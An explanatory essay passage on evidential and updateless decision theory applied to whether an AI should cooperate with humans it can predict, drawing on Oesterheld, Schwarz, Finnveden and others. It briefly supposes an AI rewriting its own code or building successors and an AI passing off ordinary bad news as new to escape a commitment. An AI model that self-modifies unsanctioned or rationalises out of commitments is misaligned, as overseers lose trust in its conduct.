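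The AI's commitment might raise the chance that the woman pays by less than this, because the two are making different decisions. She is deciding whether to give money to an AI, while the AI is deciding whether to bind itself against information it expects to get. Oesterheld has in mind agents who consider the same kind of commitment, but most people have never thought about making one. If the AI's commitment raised the chance that she pays by only 20 percentage points, the AI would lose 0.4 per game.

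An AI that hasn't yet predicted what a human will do is in a position more like hers than an AI that has. Neither of them knows what the other will do, and the AI can't act on reasons that she doesn't have. An early commitment may therefore be better evidence about her choice than a decision the AI makes after forecasting it.

Either way, the AI commits to being no more generous than the correlation justifies. Soares favours theories that recommend keeping such policies, but in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* he denies that they would lead an AI to leave humanity a share of the universe.

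An AI that can commit to paying can also commit to paying only if it forecasts that she will pay. Whether this selective policy is better depends on how strongly it indicates that she will pay. If it is as good a sign as always paying, she still pays 75% of the time, while the AI pays only 70%. The AI then wins 3 × 0.75 − 0.7 = 1.55, which is better than the 1.25 it wins by always paying. But if the selective policy is no better a sign than keeping the money, she pays 25% of the time and the AI pays 30%. The AI then wins 3 × 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.45, which is worse than keeping the money every time.

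She can't copy the selective policy exactly, because she has no forecast of what the AI will do. Her closest equivalent might be to pay or to look for an excuse not to pay. Like Oesterheld's Dennis, an AI that makes an exception to suit itself has some reason to expect similar reasoners to do the same.

### Keeping the policy once the facts are in

If the AI can really bind itself, for example by rewriting its code so that it pays without consulting the forecast, it has nothing left to decide when the forecast arrives. Even a critic of evidential cooperation can agree that an EDT agent should, by its own standards, bind itself this way. The dispute is about an AI that never bound itself or could still back out.

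Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before some information arrived, even after learning that information. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed you to, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* calls a similar idea "generalized precommitment". An updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging even if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

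*Embedded Agency* also gives a case that involves no prediction of the agent's behavior. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 50% and she loses 25 cents per game. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents in that game.

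Schwarz argues against this way of choosing in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay offers to keep quiet for a single payment of one dollar. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz asks how this is relevant, since you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He likewise thinks that someone who can see the million should take it along with the thousand. In his view, how a situation came about generally has no bearing on the right choice in it.

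Schwarz would say the same to an AI that has a forecast. The woman has chosen or soon will, nothing the AI does can affect her choice, and keeping the money leaves the AI 1 richer.

Whatever the woman does in a given game, the AI ends up with 1 more if it keeps. But over many games, AIs with a policy of paying average 0.5 more than AIs with a policy of keeping, because people pay them more often. Schwarz grants that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He prefers to judge theories by their results across many decision problems, however those problems arose, but says he can't prove that this is the better test.

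*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes Christiano as saying that part of the dispute is about what decision theory is for and what a word like "right" means. That fits this case well, because an engineer designing an AI, or an AI that hasn't yet made its forecast, wants to know which policy will do best, while an AI that already has the forecast wants to know what to do now. The answers to these two questions don't contradict each other unless a single theory has to give both.

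Schwarz's objection is stronger in a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory, he should have children, although he already knows that he exists. An updateless AI does something similar when it pays a woman after seeing her keep her money.

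### The case for staying updateless

Defenders of updateless choice reply that it protects an agent from being harmed by what it learns. An EDT agent that can't commit itself should be willing to give up to 0.5 per game to avoid seeing the forecast, because seeing it would lead the agent to keep the money. This would be awkward for an AI, which needs to understand people for many other purposes.

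In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky writes that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant. It responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so it can look at the forecast and still pay. Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but says they still have to decide in advance which of their actions will depend on which facts. The best choice depends on their prior beliefs, so two agents with different prior beliefs may choose policies that work badly together.

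Another argument for updateless choice is that EDT would recommend its own replacement. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, states a principle one might expect rational agents to satisfy: a plan is rational to choose if and only if it is rational to carry out. EDT violates this principle in the counterfactual mugging, where it recommends planning to pay before the toss but not paying after tails.

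An agent can avoid making plans it will break by predicting its own later choices and planning around them, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. In the discussion of Soto's post, Wei Dai points out that even a sophisticated agent would, if it could, rewrite itself before the toss into an agent that pays. Sylvester Kollin agrees that sophisticated choice may undermine itself in this way, but questions whether needing commitments is a defect in a theory. Assuming that it is would beg the question against Schwarz, who can say that the agent was right to want the commitment and is also right not to pay if it never made one.

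An agent that rewrites itself to be updateless might later rewrite itself again. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) looks for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

Schwarz would instead get cooperation by building agents that care about others. If a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, she has a reason to stay silent that doesn't depend on correlation. In the pay-1-give-3 game, an AI that values a dollar for the woman at more than a third of a dollar for itself will pay regardless of its forecast, even if it follows CDT. Developers who can give an AI a lasting policy of ignoring its forecasts might also be able to give it this much concern for people. The concern would work regardless of the order in which the AI learned things, and even if the AI and humans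 were not similar.

### What kind of successor an EDT agent would build

An AI that wants to commit itself could replace its own decision procedure or build another AI to act for it. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent often wouldn't choose an updateless successor.

In his example, Alice and Bob each choose an agent to play in their place. The agents play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can send a defect-bot, which never pays, or an updateless EDT agent, which takes whichever action would be the best news for her according to her original beliefs. Bob has the same two options. If both send updateless agents, the agents will almost certainly make the same choice. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to send either kind, and she doesn't think her choice of agent is evidence about which kind he sends or what his agent will do.

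An updateless agent working for Alice would pay. Its paying would be evidence that Bob's agent, if updateless, also pays, so it would expect about 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 dollars from paying and about nothing from keeping. But Alice prefers to send the defect-bot. She can work out that an updateless agent on Bob's side would pay, and she thinks it would do so whichever agent she sends. So she expects 5 dollars if she sends the defect-bot and 4 if she sends the updateless agent.

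The two updateless agents are correlated with each other, but Alice's choice of agent isn't correlated with anything Bob or his agent does. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to benefit those whose choices were correlated with its own when it chose the successor, and not to spend resources on those correlated only with the successor.

This supports Oesterheld's reply as long as the correlation exists at the time of the commitment. If the AI's decision to rewrite itself is good evidence that people pay, it should build a successor that pays them. The successor should keep paying even if it becomes so unlike people, or so good at predicting them, that its choices are no longer evidence about theirs. But if the decision to rewrite itself is no evidence about what people do, the AI should build something like a defect-bot, even if an updateless successor would have been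 very similar to people.

Finnveden also argues that the parent would want its successor to keep investigating who was correlated with the parent. Suppose the successor can find out whether the woman shared the parent's reasoning, and that people who share it pay if the successor is going to pay them. The successor could then pay only those people. At s = 0.5, it would win 2 from the half who share the parent's reasoning and an average of 1.5 from the others. Its overall average would be 1.75, compared with 1.25 from paying everyone.

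A forecast of the woman's choice is different, because it is correlated with the parent's act. If the successor used the forecast when working out how much evidence the parent's act gave about her, it would find hardly any and keep the money. The parent would therefore want the successor to use what it learns about how she reasons but ignore what it learns about what she will choose. Finnveden warns that it seems hard to say in general which evidence is safe to use.

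His defect-bot example also depends on neither side seeing which agent the other has sent. He notes that if they could, the updateless agent would be a much better choice than the defect-bot. If people can check an AI's commitment to cooperate, the AI has another reason to make it, because they may decide to cooperate when they see that it will.

### Committing with too little knowledge

The earlier an AI commits itself, the less it knows about what it is committing to. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the situations that might come up.

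In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that early AI systems might commit themselves before they have thought of important possibilities. In bargaining, an agent can gain by committing first, because others then have to adapt to it. This could push AIs to commit sooner than they otherwise would.

Their example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Alice faces a driver who can predict how she will respond to what he does. She expects him to swerve if he predicts that she will go straight whatever he does, so she commits to going straight. But he goes straight too, and she realises only then that some drivers never swerve. Her payoff would be -10 for a crash and -1 for swerving.

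If she ignores the new possibility, she may be about to crash. Macé and colleagues propose that she instead ask what probability she should have given it at the start, had she thought of it, and then follow the policy that would have been best. Continuing is best only if that probability is below one in ten. If she thinks it should have been one half, she would have lost 5 on average with her policy, so she swerves.

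This flexibility makes her easier to exploit. An ordinary driver who knows how she thinks can keep going on purpose, so that she remembers the drivers who never swerve and gets out of his way. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid such exploitation and still be the best one, judged by what the agent later understands. They think it is better to accept the risk.

An AI that has committed to paying people could use the same approach. Suppose it put s at 0.5 and later thinks of a new explanation for human cooperation. If it decides that s should have been 0.2, the commitment was worth −0.4 all along, and it should stop paying. A forecast that a particular woman will keep her money is not a reason to stop, because the AI always knew that some people would. But an AI that wants out of a commitment may find it easy to describe ordinary bad news as a possibility it had never thought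 of.

### Which comes first, the knowledge or the commitment?

Oesterheld expects an AI to think about cooperation before it knows how people behave. That would be natural for an AI that reasons from a few general principles and studies human psychology later, but language models develop in a different order. Developers first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then train it to act as an assistant or agent. So before the model makes any considered choice, it has learned from records of how people behave, including published experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. Neither Oesterheld nor Finnveden discusses this difficulty, and what follows about language models goes beyond their work.

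A model's views about decision theory may come from the same text that teaches it about human behavior. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test in which the leading models agreed on several puzzles, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It suggests that they may have picked up these answers from online writing about decision theory. If so, a model learns about superrationality and human behavior in the same stage of training, and has no chance to commit itself after learning the first but before learning the second.

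Training on human text gives a model the ability to forecast what a particular woman will do in a game she hasn't played yet, but not the forecast itself. The model can therefore still commit itself before it makes the forecast. It may have to do this before it meets her, since a model that predicts people well might form an expectation as soon as it reads a description of her. In practice, it would need a general rule about how to treat people. A rule of paying everyone is worth adopting if d, averaged over everyone the model will play with, is above one third.

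Such a forecast would also be largely a calculation from what the model already knows, and people who accept updateless choice disagree about whether an agent should ignore its calculations when it chooses a policy. One commenter on Soto's post would have the agent ignore what it has observed but use everything it has worked out. Under that rule, an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. But the model could then use its forecast and keep the money, unless it had bound itself in some other way. Soto replies that there is no sharp line between observing and calculating.

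A model that has already learned too much to commit in time might try to choose as if it had committed before its training. It would have to invent the beliefs of an earlier self that never existed. Macé and colleagues define "time 0" as the point of view from which an agent decides to become updateless, and for a language model this comes after it has read about people. If it tries to set aside everything it learned from human text, it also loses most of its reasons for thinking it resembles people, and with them its estimate of s. It could keep the evidence of similarity and set aside only the evidence of what people choose, but it is hard to see why its imaginary earlier self would have known exactly that much.

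An AI might also learn too early who has power. Finnveden imagines two sides that each have a 50% chance of becoming the powerful one later, and that could agree that whichever does will help the other. Suppose the powerful side can give up 1 to give the other 3, and their decisions are certain to match. Before either knows who will have power, a policy of helping gives each an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Once an AI knows that it is the powerful one, it gives up 1 by helping and gets nothing back. An AI that first considers such a policy after gaining power over humans is too late to benefit from it, even if it can't predict what any of them would have done in its place.

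In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden discusses the danger of learning too much too early when it comes to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that distant agents benefit one another's values on evidential grounds. He also worries about unwise commitments, and suggests that developers might do well to steer early AI systems away from such questions until both the systems and people can handle them better. But an AI that kept learning about people in the meantime could lose the chance to make the commitment that Oesterheld recommends.

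## An AI that knows how often humans cooperate, but not what each one does

Scott Buresh, one of the twenty friends in Hofstadter's experiment, tried to predict the others by looking at himself. Oesterheld quotes his explanation. Buresh assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate. If six of the other nineteen did, he would earn 18 dollars by cooperating and 43 by defecting, so he defected. His estimate was good, as six of the twenty players cooperated.

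Buresh had no idea which six people it would be. An AI that has read a lot of surveys and experiments may similarly have a good estimate of how often people cooperate but no forecast of what a particular person will do. Buresh based his estimate on his own inclination, but treated it as fixed when he chose. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much one more case should change an estimate, which depends on how many cases the estimate already rests on.

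### The AI as one more observation

Suppose the AI regards itself and all humans as members of one group, in which everyone cooperates with the same unknown probability. Call this probability the rate. The AI starts out thinking that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It then sees n people choose, and k of them cooperate. By a standard result called Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next person cooperates is

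(k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the share of cooperators the AI would have seen if its records had contained one extra cooperator and one extra defector from the start. The AI's own choice is one more observation of the group, so

P(she cooperates given that the AI cooperates) = (k + 2)/(n + 3)

P(she cooperates given that the AI defects) = (k + 1)/(n + 3)

and subtracting gives

d = 1/(n + 3)

Suppose the AI has seen seven people choose, and two of them cooperated. It puts the chance that the next person cooperates at 3/9, or 33%. Its own choice would raise this to 40% if it cooperates or lower it to 30% if it doesn't, so d is 0.1. The number of cooperators, k, cancels out, so d would be the same if all seven had cooperated.

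In the pay-1-give-3 game, an EDT agent cooperates only if d exceeds one third. If the AI has observed nobody, d is exactly one third and it is indifferent. After it has seen one person choose, d is a quarter and it keeps its money. After a million people, d is about one in a million, and cooperating with any one person on evidential grounds would make sense only if that person's cooperation were worth about a million times what the AI gave up.

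A different prior changes these figures, but not for long. Hofstadter's argument for superrationality amounts to a prior on which the rate is either 0 or 100%, because reasoning gives everyone the same answer. On that prior d is 1, but one cooperator and one defector are enough to refute it. At the other extreme, the AI may already be confident about the rate. Oesterheld imagines someone who thinks that roughly 0.1% of a large group cooperate and then learns that one randomly chosen member does. He says she should raise her estimate by an amount that depends on how confident she was. The estimate doubles to 0.2% if her confidence was equivalent to a thousand observations, but rises only to 0.1001% if it was equivalent to a million.

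The rate, like the bad food in the theatre company example, is a common cause of everyone's choices. An AI that knew the rate exactly would get no further evidence about a randomly chosen person from its own choice, but it could still get evidence about someone it particularly resembles. Suppose 30% of people think in a way that always leads them to pay, the other 70% think in a way that never does, and the AI doesn't yet know which way it thinks. If it plays with a random person, it learns only about itself from its choice. But if it plays with a woman selected because she thinks as it does, it also learns what she will do, even though it already knew the rate.

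### Small per person, large in total

In an opinion poll of a million people from a population of a billion, each respondent represents a thousand people. The AI's choice is like one more response, so it should change the AI's estimate of the total number of cooperators by about a thousand. By the formula, with a billion people still unobserved, the AI's cooperation raises the expected number of cooperators by 1,000,000,000/1,000,003, or about 1,000.

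The AI may doubt that it belongs to the same group as humans. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, and its choice doesn't change that probability, then d falls to a hundredth of its earlier value and the total falls to about 10. The table gives the totals for a billion unobserved people.

| People observed | d per person | Extra cooperators | If the AI has a 1% chance of being in the group |
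|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 333 million | 3.3 million |
| 7 | 1/10 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 97 | 1/100 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The total helps the AI only if it can influence many people's choices without paying separately for each. Suppose a billion people and the AI play Oesterheld's donation game, in which each cooperator gives every other player 2 dollars and each defector gets 5 dollars. Cooperating costs the AI 5 dollars, however many players there are. A thousand more cooperators are worth 2,000 dollars to it, and even ten are worth 20, so an EDT agent cooperates. If the AI instead plays the pay-1-give-3 game with each of the billion people, paying every time costs it a billion dollars, and a thousand more cooperators bring in only about 3,000.

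The AI could never check that its choice had made this difference. After a million observations with a cooperation rate near 30%, its estimate of the number of cooperators among the remaining billion could still be off by several hundred thousand. Under EDT, a change of 1,000 in the expected number still counts in full.

In practice, an AI's causal effect on people might matter much more than the evidence its choice gives. If its cooperation became public and persuaded one person in 100,000 to cooperate, that would be 10,000 people out of a billion, or ten times the evidential effect. Oesterheld thinks causal effects may well matter more on Earth, because there are too few people for slight correlations to add up to much. He therefore applies the argument to a much larger population.

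### Distant agents

Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes ECL as the idea that agents can gain by cooperating with similar agents who have different values and live in causally disconnected parts of a large universe. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering, but little suffering is left in her part of the universe. She can add 1 unit toward her own goal, or 100 units toward the goals of distant agents who also value things like art and science. Helping them is evidence that agents with other goals make similar choices, and some of them will be able to reduce a lot of suffering where they live.

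Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of distant agents don't correlate with us in this decision. If a billion others remain and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. In the rate model, d is 1% for someone who has seen 97 members of the group choose, so Oesterheld implicitly assumes that we know very little about how such agents behave. That is reasonable for aliens we have never encountered. For an AI that has seen a million people choose, the expected number of additional cooperators is ten thousand times smaller.

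If you have a small, mostly independent chance of influencing each member of a huge population, you very likely influence many of them. Oesterheld uses a box of a million balls to distinguish this from Pascal's mugging, in which someone gives in to a demand because of a minute chance of an enormous reward. If each draw has an independent one in a thousand chance of producing a blue ball, you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls.

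*Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, accepts an exception to this reply. If you have a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing no one, the chances aren't independent, so a large population doesn't make success likely. An AI with a 1% chance of being in the same group as humans is in this position. Its total of 10 is the average of a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 99% chance of nothing. A 1% chance is too high to count as Pascal's mugging, but the objection would become serious if the AI relied on a chance of one in a billion.

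Some people's choices might also go the opposite way from the AI's, which would reduce the total. Oesterheld considers this unlikely, since it would mean that learning of one cooperator should make you expect fewer others. The reduction is also mathematically limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Oesterheld's calculation implies that in a group whose members are all equally likely to cooperate, one member's cooperation can't, on average, lower the expected number of other cooperators by more than one, though it can raise that number by as much as the whole group. But this limit applies to the average member, and an AI among humans might not be average.

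### Who counts as the same group

Whether the AI belongs to the group depends partly on why it cooperates. Oesterheld's rule is that acting for a reason is no evidence about agents who lack that reason, and this applies to superrational reasons too. If the other nineteen players in the donation game constantly make fun of superrationality, cooperating for superrational reasons is no evidence that they will cooperate.

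This rule removes almost everybody from both the total and the AI's records, and the two changes largely cancel out. Suppose one person in 10,000 chooses by thinking about what her choice indicates. The AI's cooperation is then evidence about only 100,000 of the billion unobserved people. If the AI can pick out the people in its records who chose this way, it has only 100 relevant observations, so d for each of the 100,000 is 1/103. The expected number of extra cooperators is about 970, almost the same as before. If nobody chooses this way, the total is zero.

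The rule also limits how an AI can use its resemblance to people. Suppose an AI gives to others out of kindness, and its kindness is evidence of similar kindness in people. To exploit this fact, the AI has to think about it. Once it gives because giving would be good news about others, it has a reason that most kind people don't have, and its giving may be evidence only of what other agents with this reason do. The AI therefore can't deliberately use all the influence it has. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* raises the same difficulty: an agent has to show that its choice is still correlated with someone else's after it has taken the correlation into account.

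An experiment that Oesterheld cites gives an idea of how many people choose for such reasons. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had participants play a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes told them what the other player had chosen. Of those told that the other player had defected, 3% cooperated, compared with 16% of those told that the other had cooperated and 37% of those told nothing. So at least 18% cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice but would have defected if they had known it, whichever it was.

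An EDT agent with a d above the threshold would behave this way. Oesterheld points out that the pattern is hard to explain by kindness or concern for reputation, because both would be reasons to return a favour. However, the usual explanation is that the participants were irrational, perhaps because they didn't think through what they would do in each case. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong intuitions of this sort in everyday life, and concludes that someone who takes the argument seriously doesn't correlate strongly with the average person.

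It can also be hard to tell which human choices belong in the AI's records, because humans rarely face the choices an AI faces. Finnveden notes in *Asymmetric ECL* that it isn't always clear which of another agent's actions is analogous to one's own. For example, if the AI is deciding whether to share a large amount of computing power, the equivalent human decision is unclear, and the AI may learn little about it from a record of who shared ten dollars in a laboratory.

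### Stronger links with agents who share one's goals

A small influence on many people may be worth less than it appears if the AI has a larger influence on agents that share its goals. When the AI cooperates, it should expect those agents to cooperate too, which means they also give up some of what the AI wants.

Suppose an AI and its copies number 1,000 and all pursue the same goal. Each one that cooperates sacrifices 5 units of this goal, and each human who cooperates adds 2. The copies are certain to make the same choice, so together they count as only one observation of the group. After observing a million people, the AI can expect 1,000 more humans to cooperate if it does, which adds 2,000 units. But the copies together would give up 5,000, so the AI does better to defect. If it had observed only 97 people, the expected gain from humans would have been 20 million units. Learning how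 often humans cooperate reduced the AI's influence on humans but not on its copies.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises this kind of problem for ECL. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks ECL may therefore give no practical guidance to humans and early AIs, and probably none to advanced superintelligences either. An agent could have a large total influence across a vast number of others and still have no reason to change its behaviour.

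Proportions also matter more than absolute amounts in Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. He gives each distant civilisation a probability that it makes the choice corresponding to ours, and otherwise treats its choice as independent of ours. The probability is zero for civilisations with no analogous reason to act. If all these probabilities became a thousand times smaller, his formula for how much weight to give other civilisations' values would give the same answer, as long as the total remained large. The answer would change if our influence on civilisations with different values shrank faster than the rest. Finnveden guesses that this influence is on average about a third as strong as our influence on civilisations that share our values, but says he feels "pretty clueless" about it.

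One reason to expect a large difference is that shared reasoning usually has a shared origin. Jim compares this to evolution in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023). Two animals that look and behave alike are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes resemble each other. Similarly, if Alice wants a partner whose decision matches her own, she should choose her own self from before lunch over a stranger elsewhere in the universe who accepts the same decision theory. But the upbringing or genes that made two agents think alike probably also gave them similar values. Alice's choice would then be evidence mostly about agents who already want what she wants.

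Oesterheld is less pessimistic. He points out that agents with very different goals can accept the same decision theory, since a theory like EDT doesn't specify what an agent should value. Jim replies that the agents must also process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. He thinks even a person's mood can change how she reasons about such a problem.

An AI might learn how to reason about cooperation from human writing, and its developers might then train it to have goals quite different from people's. In that case, its choices could be correlated with those of people who don't share its goals. But they would probably be correlated even more strongly with the choices of other copies of the AI, as in the example above.

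### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

So far, the AI's million observations have all been of people facing the same decision as the people it hasn't seen. But how often people cooperate varies by situation. Someone who knows how often students cooperate in a laboratory game for a few dollars knows much less exactly how often people would keep a promise to an AI when nobody could check. A million observations of the laboratory game can't remove this uncertainty, because the game is a different situation.

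The rate model can take this into account. For any prior, it gives

d = (variance of the rate) / (m × (1 − m))

where m is the AI's best estimate of the rate, and the variance measures how unsure the AI is about it. Suppose the AI knows that 30% of people cooperate in the familiar situation and takes this as its estimate for the new one, but expects to be off by about 10 percentage points (a standard deviation of 0.1). Then d is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. The AI is as uncertain as if it had a uniform prior and had seen only 18 people face the new situation, despite its million observations of the old one. Over a billion people, its cooperation raises the expected number of cooperators by about 48 million, compared with 1,000 in the familiar situation.

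This influence fades once the AI can see what people do in the new situation. A hundred observations reduce d from about 0.05 to 0.008. An AI that understands people well might also predict the new rate before anyone has made the choice. If its prediction were accurate to within about one percentage point, d would start at only 0.0005, although that would still add up to almost 480,000 people in a billion.

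In a game with one person, even the larger of these figures is too small. If the AI estimates the cooperation rate at 30%, its uncertainty about that rate would have to be more than about 26 percentage points for d to exceed one third. An AI that uncertain about how people behave could hardly be said to predict them.

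## Three agents who can each influence only one neighbour

When an AI has a forecast of a woman's choice, she can have evidential influence over the AI while it has little or none over her. In the pay-1-give-3 game, if there is an even chance that the two choices come from the same reasoning, each player's influence on the other starts at 0.5. Giving the AI a 90% accurate forecast of her choice lowers its influence on her to 0.21, and a perfect forecast would lower it to zero. She has no forecast of the AI, so her influence on it stays at 0.5.

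They can disagree this much only because they have different information or different beliefs. If two agents, A and B, give the same probability to every combination of choices, then

influence of A on B = [P(both pay) − P(A pays) × P(B pays)] / [P(A pays) × P(A keeps)]

The influence of B on A has the same numerator as the influence of A on B, so if one is zero, the other is too, but they can differ in size. For example, if the AI pays half the time, and the woman pays 10% of the time and only when the AI does, the AI's influence on her is 0.2 and her influence on the AI is 0.56.

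What should an agent do about someone who can influence it but whom it can't influence? Finnveden works out an answer for three agents.

### Whom to pay

Alice, Bob and Carol each have two buttons. Each button costs 1 dollar to press and sends 3 dollars to one of the other two. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, as does Bob on Carol and Carol on Alice. Nobody has any influence in the other direction, so Alice's choice gives her no evidence about Carol's.

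It is tempting to think that Alice should pay Bob, since he is the one she can influence. But if Alice pays the person she can influence, that is evidence that Bob does the same, and the person he can influence is Carol. Alice has then spent a dollar on good news for Carol. If she instead pays Carol, who can influence her, that is evidence that Bob pays the person who can influence him, and that person is Alice. Compared with pressing nothing, she can expect:

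From paying Bob: 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1

From paying Carol: 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50

From paying both: 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.50

Bob and Carol face the same sums, so each of the three pays the person who can influence them. Alice pays Carol without expecting anything from her, and all three end up 2 dollars richer.

Finnveden thinks this generalises. An agent who can influence Bob wants him to help the people who can influence him, so she should help the people who can influence her. He says this probably works only if the influence runs in a closed circle, or possibly along an infinite line. He compares it to a market where people can borrow money to buy each other's goods but must repay all their debts before they leave. Alice will sell to Carol even if Carol has nothing Alice wants, as long as Carol's money can be traced back to someone who does.

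The result depends on which of Bob's acts corresponds to which of Alice's. If Alice paid Carol because everyone likes Carol, her payment would be evidence that Bob pays Carol too, which doesn't benefit Alice.

### Seeing what one neighbour did

The one-way influence in the button game could come from what each agent has already seen. In another of Finnveden's examples, three players sit in a circle, and each can pay 1 dollar to send 10 dollars to the person on their right. Before choosing, each hears whether the person on their right paid. Somebody has to go first, so one player is picked at random and given a made-up report, with "paid" and "didn't pay" equally likely.

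Carol sits on Alice's right and Bob on her left. Alice has heard what Carol did, so her own choice gives her little further evidence about it. But she has heard nothing about Bob, the only one who can send her money. Paying Carol is still evidence that Bob pays Alice, so Alice has a reason to pay.

Finnveden doesn't put numbers on these influences, but the rate model from the previous section gives some, if the reports themselves don't change what people do. Before any reports, Alice has an influence of one third on each neighbour. One report in three is made up, and half of those happen to be true, so a report is right five times in six. After hearing her report about Carol, Alice has an influence of 0.19 on Carol and 0.30 on Bob. Her influence on Bob falls slightly because evidence about Carol is also evidence about people in general. She still gains about 2 dollars in expectation by paying.

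In a circle of a hundred people, hardly anyone gets a made-up report. Alice's influence is then below 0.01 on the person to her right and about 0.25 on the person to her left, and paying gains her $1.50. If each payment sent $3 instead of $10, she would do better in both circles to keep her money.

Bob will usually hear what Alice did, and if he copies her, her payment helps to cause his. A CDT agent could then have a reason to pay as well. The reports may also weaken the similarity between Alice and Bob. If Alice pays after hearing that Carol kept her money, Bob hears a different report from the one she heard. Finnveden replies that the argument for paying is the same after either report, so players who accept it will probably pay whatever they hear.

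### An AI and a human on their own

With only two parties, one-way influence gives the AI no evidential reason to help. Suppose the AI has a perfect forecast of the woman's choice. She may think that her paying is evidence that the AI pays, but the AI's own choice gives it no further evidence about hers, so it keeps its money. If she understands this, she also loses her influence over the AI, because she knows that it will keep its money whatever she does.

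An imperfect forecast leaves the AI with some influence, so a deal may still be possible if the amounts can be adjusted. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden describes a case where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice, dollar for dollar. Each has an influence of 0.5 on the other, so each counts only half of what the other gives. Alice therefore gains if Bob transfers more than $2, and Bob gains if he transfers less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

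Put the AI in Alice's place, with its influence reduced to 0.21 by a forecast. It now needs the woman to transfer more than 4.76, but she still won't go above 2.50, so there is no deal. Finnveden derives a general condition for cases like this. Call the amount one side gains for each dollar the other gives up the giver's leverage. A deal that both sides expect to gain from exists only if

(influence of A on B) × (influence of B on A) × (leverage of A) × (leverage of B) > 1

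In the example with the forecast, the product is 0.21 × 0.5 × 5 × 1, or about 0.53. If the AI's dollar gave her 10 dollars instead of 5, the product would be 1.05. She would then be willing to transfer up to 5 dollars, just above the 4.76 that the AI needs. High leverage can therefore make up for weak influence, but if either influence is zero, the product is zero whatever the leverage.

### Adding a third party

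Applying Finnveden's circle to an AI that predicts humans goes beyond his work. The AI takes Alice's place, a third party takes Bob's, and the woman takes Carol's. The AI can't forecast the third party's choice, and the third party can't forecast the woman's. If each has an influence of 0.5 on the next, the AI pays the woman, she pays the third party, and the third party pays the AI. The AI gains 50 cents in expectation by paying her even if it knows exactly what she will do, because its gain depends on the third party's choice.

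If the third party thinks like her, though, the AI also learns something about him from the forecast. This weakens the AI's influence on him, just as the report about Carol weakened Alice's influence on Bob.

If the AI and the third party can influence and help each other, they can make a deal without the woman. With the same numbers, the AI again gains 50 cents, so it has no particular reason to include her. She is needed only if the third party cannot influence the AI or the AI cannot help him directly.

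In Oesterheld's donation circle, each of six players can either give 5 dollars to the next player in the circle or keep 2 dollars. A player can't get anything back from the person she gives to. But her giving is evidence that the player before her gives too, and an EDT agent gives if her influence on that player is above 0.4, regardless of the circle's length. If the players relied on rewards and punishments in repeated games instead, a player's generosity would have to affect everyone in turn before it came back to her, and a single player who didn't respond would stop it from coming back.

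Oesterheld also considers a long line of players, each of whom can keep some money or give it up to help only the next player. If they don't know their positions, each probably has someone before her whose choice resembles her own, so it makes sense to give. If they do know their positions, nobody gives. The first player keeps the money because there is nobody before her, the second knows this and also keeps it, and so on.

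A line like this might give an AI a reason to help humans who can do nothing for anyone. Suppose that more capable systems can predict less capable ones, but not the other way round, so that an AI that predicts humans may itself be predictable by a system above it. The AI can't influence the humans' choices because it already knows them, but it may influence the choice of the system above, which it doesn't know. If it helps those less capable than itself, that is evidence that the system above does the same. With an influence of 0.5 on such a system, and the usual payoffs of 3 for 1, the AI should help humans if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that such a system exists and can help it.

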